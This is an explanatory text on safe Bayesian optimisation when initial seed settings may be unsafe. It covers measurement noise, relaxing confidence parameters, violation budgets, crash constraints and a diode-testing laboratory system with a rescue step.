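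StageOpt also relies on the expert's judgement that the seeds are safe, and it rules out negative values there from the start. If measurements then put a seed's value between −0.7 and −0.3, no value fits both the measurements and that assumption. The theorem's premise is then false, so its guarantee doesn't cover the trials that follow. SGP-UCB is even more vulnerable to an unsafe seed because it draws its first trials at random from the seeds. If one of five seeds were unsafe, an initial phase of 100 rounds would include about 20 unsafe trials unless somebody removed that seed.

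The engineer should also doubt the other four seeds, which come from the same expert and may reflect the same mistaken belief. Under the zero-mean GP of the earlier example, a seed half a lengthscale from the failed one has an 18% chance of being safe, and a seed a full lengthscale away has a 35% chance. She would do better to show the expert the result than to try the next seed.

### Noise makes a seed look safe

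An unsafe setting can produce a measurement that looks safe. If q = −0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, 31% of measurements at that setting will be 0 or higher.

The engineer can guard against this by repeating the measurement. If n measurements average m and the noise has standard deviation s, the one-sided 95% lower bound on q is m − 1.645s/√n. The seed is therefore confirmed once

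n ≥ (1.645 s/m)².

With an average of 0.1 and s = 0.2, the right-hand side is 10.8, so she needs 11 measurements. An average of 0.05 would take 44 and an average of 0.2 only 3. Picking a seed with more margin usually takes fewer measurements than confirming one near the limit.

Planning for 11 measurements is optimistic, though, because if the true margin is 0.1, their average will fall short of the required value about half the time. She needs 25 measurements for an 80% chance of confirming such a seed.

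Each repeat is also another trial at a setting that may be unsafe. If q is really −0.1, 11 repeats mean 11 violations. She can limit them by stopping as soon as the running average looks bad, but she shouldn't approve the seed early on a good average, because checking after every measurement gives an unsafe seed more chances to pass by luck. Repeats also can't correct a systematic error, such as a thermometer that always reads five degrees too low.

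A lucky measurement can make an unsafe seed look safe, which violates the assumption that the seeds are safe. The guarantee for later trials can still hold, because a GP with the correct noise level accounts for measurement error. After a single measurement of 0.1 with s = 0.2, it gives the seed a 69% chance of being safe, which is too low for certification. If the engineer had set the noise to 0.05, the same measurement would have given 97.7%, enough to certify the seed at γ = 0.05.

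### Safe seeds that certify nothing

If the seeds are safe but the model certifies nothing as safe, the algorithm runs no trials, so any safety guarantees still hold. But the engineer makes no progress, as in the SafeOpt runs described earlier that never started.

Lowering β is one option, but it accepts more risk without adding any information about the engine. Reducing β from 2 to 1 lowers the nominal one-sided confidence from 97.7% to 84.1%, so the accepted chance that a setting is unsafe rises about sevenfold, from 2.3% to 15.9%.

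Suppose the only seed measured 0.15, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. At β = 2, no setting passes the safety test, not even the seed. At β = 1, every setting within 0.11 lengthscales of the seed passes, but one at the edge of that range has a 16% chance of being unsafe. If the engineer instead measures the seed again and gets another 0.15, the seed passes at the original β = 2, although the certified radius is only 0.024 lengthscales. When the seed is likely to be safe, she should repeat the measurement before lowering β.

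Safe ASNG, the method for strings of bits, makes a similar concession by lowering its Lipschitz estimate L when it can't certify anything new, which can help if the estimate was too cautious. In one test with 25 bits, Uchida and colleagues varied how many recent safe solutions the method keeps. When it kept 6,250, L stayed too high, so the safe region never reached the true limit and the method stagnated. When it kept 250, the correction to L prevented this. But the engineer can't tell from an empty certified set whether her model is too cautious or the danger is real.

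### The budget ends before there are enough safe points

Li and colleagues train their network on simulated systems, each of which needs an initial dataset. They draw N settings at random from a central box that they presume safe, such as the middle fifth of each input's range, and keep those that measure safe. They repeat this until they have N safe measurements, for at most 50 rounds. If they still have fewer than N, they fill the remaining places from the last batch, whether or not those settings are safe.

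Fifty rounds give 50N draws, so the budget is just sufficient on average if 2% of the draws are measured as safe. The table shows how often the budget is too small.

| Share of draws that measure safe | Chance of running out, N = 1 | Chance of running out, N = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | Practically 0 |
| 5% | 7.7% | Below 0.1% |
| 2% | 36% | 46% |
| 1% | 61% | 97% |

The rule therefore matters mainly when the simulated system is unsafe by a clear margin across almost the whole central box. The margin is needed because noise alone makes more than 2% of measurements look safe unless q is at least two noise standard deviations below the limit. Such systems are rare in the simulation, where the prior mean makes the centre safe in most cases.

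Unsafe initial points do little harm in training, because nobody gets hurt and the network still receives correct safety values. The training objective also limits the influence of a system with no safe settings. For each setting the network chooses, but not for the initial points, the objective adds a safety score of −ln max(γ, p), where p is the predicted probability that the setting is unsafe. With γ = 0.05, this score is 3.0 for a setting that meets the tolerance and 0 for one that is certainly unsafe. A system with no safe settings can therefore lose at most 3 points per choice, which the training averages with the results from other systems. Without the 50-round limit, a single system with no safe setting in its box could hold up the training indefinitely.

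Li and colleagues use this rule only in simulation. On a real engine it would be dangerous, because with N = 10 and 2% of draws safe, the engineer would run 500 trials, about 490 of them with unsafe measurements, before the rule took effect.

An engineer who draws settings from a presumed safe region should stop much earlier. If 95% of the region were safe, the chance of two or more unsafe settings among the first three would be 0.7%, so such a result means she was probably wrong about the region.

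She also doesn't have to fill the dataset. If she wanted ten safe measurements and has four, those four are still valid, but the GP certifies less. Any guarantee that depends on the size of the dataset no longer holds. Zimmer and colleagues, for example, require enough safe trajectories to calibrate the GP, and four points may give a badly fitted lengthscale.

### A diode-testing system with a rescue step

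*Autonomous Reliability Qualification of Ga2O3-based diode sensors via Safe Active Learning* (Fébba, Callahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated laboratory system that tests how a gallium oxide diode, which senses hydrogen and temperature, holds up under stress. Each setting combines a temperature between 350 and 550 °C with a hydrogen concentration between 0 and 800 parts per million (ppm). The system has rules for when a measurement is invalid, when no setting is certified as safe, and when a formerly safe setting may have become unsafe.

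A diode should conduct in one direction and block current in the other. The safety value is therefore its rectification ratio, the forward current divided by the reverse current at the same voltage. A setting is unsafe if this ratio is below a threshold h. (The paper gives h as 50 in a figure from the experiment and as 150 in the list of parameters.) The diode ages during the tests, so a safe setting can become unsafe. The GP includes time as a third input and models the logarithm of the ratio.

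The system works as follows.

1. It measures four seeds, at 350 to 370 °C and 0 to 200 ppm, near the mild end of the range. At each one it waits for temperature, gas flow and current to settle, runs four voltage sweeps and takes the median ratio.
2. If too many sweeps at a setting are invalid, it bans that setting permanently. It ends the campaign after more than five invalid experiments in a row.
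3. It fits the GP and computes lower confidence bounds with β = 3.5. Because it can't know how long the next measurement will take, it considers a range of possible finishing times. A setting passes if its bound is at or above h for at least 95% of them.
4. It also requires each setting to be close to one that has already measured safe. The maximum distance is 25 °C and 100 ppm during the first five trials after the seeds, and 50 °C and 200 ppm later.
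5. If no setting passes, it multiplies β by 0.85 and repeats the test, down to a chosen minimum.
6. If there is still no candidate, it starts the rescue step. It returns to the most recent setting that measured safe and measures it several more times.

The rescue step can end in three ways. If most of the new measurements are safe, the system attributes the problem to the model, adds the data and resumes exploration. If the results are mixed, it treats the setting as close to the limit and moves to a second phase, which gradually lowers h. If most are unsafe or invalid, it ends the campaign.

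The system applies bans only to invalid measurements. It keeps unsafe but valid results in the dataset, where they help the GP locate the limit. However, it could misclassify a total failure as an invalid measurement, because it discards ratios below 1 as physically implausible, and a completely ruined diode conducts about equally in both directions, which gives a ratio close to 1.

The system doesn't check the seeds before trying them, so their safety depends on the people who chose them. If all four seeds had measured unsafe, relaxing β would not have helped, because no setting would have been close to a safe measurement. The rescue step would also have had no safe setting to return to.

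The table shows the risk of each relaxation. The third column gives the chance that a setting that only just passes the test is unsafe at one particular time. The last column gives the chance that it is unsafe at one or more of 20 possible finishing times, treating the times as independent, as Fébba and colleagues do in their calculation for β = 3.5.

| Relaxations | β | Unsafe at one time | Unsafe at any of 20 times |
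|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.50 | 0.02% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 2.98 | 0.15% | 3% |
| 2 | 2.53 | 0.6% | 11% |
| 3 | 2.15 | 1.6% | 27% |
| 4 | 1.83 | 3.4% | 50% |
| 5 | 1.55 | 6.0% | 71% |

The last column overstates the risk, since a diode that is safe at one moment is very likely to be safe an hour later. But even the third column rises more than 250-fold over five relaxations. The published parameters don't include the minimum β, so they don't show how far the system could have lowered β.

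The rescue step is better justified than the relaxation because it collects new evidence, but its majority rule is weak when there are only a few repeats. An unsafe setting that measures safe 31% of the time, as in the noise example above, would measure safe in at least two of three repeats 23% of the time.

In the experiment, the system ran 100 trials with the fixed threshold and banned no setting. Fébba and colleagues attribute the one trial that measured as unsafe to faulty sweeps, because the last three of its four sweeps gave far lower ratios than the first, and the trials just before and after it were reliable. That explanation is plausible, and it shows that noise can make a safe setting look unsafe. They don't report whether the run ever relaxed β or needed a rescue, so the experiment gives little evidence of how well those steps work.

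In the second phase, 24 of 100 trials fell below the original threshold, and 9 of these also fell below the lowered one. Fébba and colleagues intended this because they wanted to observe degradation. They describe the rules of the rescue step as conservative and meant to preserve the device. That description fits ending the campaign, but hardly fits lowering the threshold after mixed results. Lowering it is reasonable only because the diode is a test piece.

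### Searching when no safe point is known

Ordinary constrained Bayesian optimisation allows violations during the search, so it can start without a safe point. Gelbart, Snoek and Adams (2014), in *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints*, give the example of a company that wants a cookie with fewer calories that at least 95% of tasters will like. If a recipe fails, the company loses only a taste test.

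Gelbart and colleagues usually score a setting by multiplying its expected improvement over the best result so far that meets the constraints by the probability that the setting also meets them. If no result has met the constraints yet, as can happen at the start, they ignore the objective and try the setting most likely to satisfy the constraints.

This rule can lead to very different choices from safe exploration. If the first trial in the earlier GP example measures −0.5, like the failed seed above, the chance of safety is highest far from that trial, at close to 50%. A safe algorithm stops here because no setting reaches 95%. The constrained search instead tries a setting far from the failure, where the data provide almost no information.

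A second failure can indicate where to search next. Suppose a trial half a lengthscale from the first one measures −0.1. The model now predicts further improvement in that direction, and the probability of safety rises to about 72% one lengthscale from the first trial. A trial there would still have about a 28% chance of failing.

Some methods try to find the whole boundary of the safe region instead of a single safe point. *On Bayesian Search for the Feasible Space Under Computationally Expensive Constraints* (2020) models each constraint with a GP and chooses trials to locate this boundary. In one example with two constraints, a few observations are enough to approximate the safe region well. According to *Constrained Bayesian Optimization Under Partial Observations* (2023), methods of this type can be "excessively aggressive" and slow the optimisation. They are also a poor choice for a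 cold start when violations have serious consequences, because a setting that the model places right on the boundary has about a 50% chance of being unsafe.

### Violation budgets and crashes

One compromise is to limit the number of violations. *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures* (2020) allows at most B violations in T trials. The paper restricts this approach to problems that are not safety-critical, but treats the limit as strict.

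The required budget B depends on the share of settings that are safe. If the engineer draws at random and 65% of the settings are safe, she has a 96% chance of finding a safe one before exceeding a budget of two violations. If only 20% are safe, she needs a budget of 13 for the same chance. She doesn't know the share beforehand, so she may use up the budget and still have no safe setting to start from, though she will know some unsafe ones.

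These calculations assume that an unsafe trial returns a safety value. With a crash constraint, it may return only the fact that the experiment failed. Stenger and colleagues also count a trial as a crash if an operator or an automatic safety function aborts it, so a crash need not involve damage. If a near miss and a serious failure are both recorded only as crashes, the GP can't use the difference between them, which makes a safe setting harder to find.

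A simple remedy is to record a fixed bad value for every crash. The engineer's choice of value determines how large an area the search avoids. Under the same GP, a setting one lengthscale from a crash has a 23% chance of being safe if the crash is recorded as −1, but less than 0.01% if it is recorded as −5. A GP also needs the function to be smooth at the border between successful and crashed trials, and Stenger and colleagues warn that keeping it smooth may take considerable expertise. Other methods use the data recorded before the crash, add artificial data points based on the GP's pessimistic predictions, or train a separate classifier to predict crashes.

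### When a violation can be undone

The right response depends mainly on whether a violation is reversible. If a dose could permanently injure a patient, the trial should stop at the first unsafe result, and the physicians should reconsider their beliefs about the dose. In such a trial, an empty certified set is a reason not to continue, and lowering β would change the model's risk estimate without making the dose safer. Repeated measurements are defensible only with separate evidence that the dose is safe.

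On a test bench, an engineer may be able to cut the load within seconds of a high temperature reading. If briefly exceeding the temperature limit does no damage, she can reasonably set a violation budget or lower β to a value chosen in advance. Deciding beforehand matters because each failure makes it more tempting to relax the rules. In reinforcement learning, a prior policy can sometimes offer a similar way to recover, if it is safe from the state the system has reached.

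A diode under test lies between these cases. The laboratory can replace it, but damage to it is permanent and changes its behaviour in later trials. Early violations can therefore spoil the experiment even if the diode is expendable, because the remaining measurements come from a damaged diode.

Gelbart and colleagues propose that the engineer search freely for the first safe point if a violation wastes only computing time or a taste test. But for a chemical synthesis in which some combinations of reagents are known to explode, they reject finding the limit by "trial and error explosions" and want the chemist to specify the forbidden combinations before the search begins.
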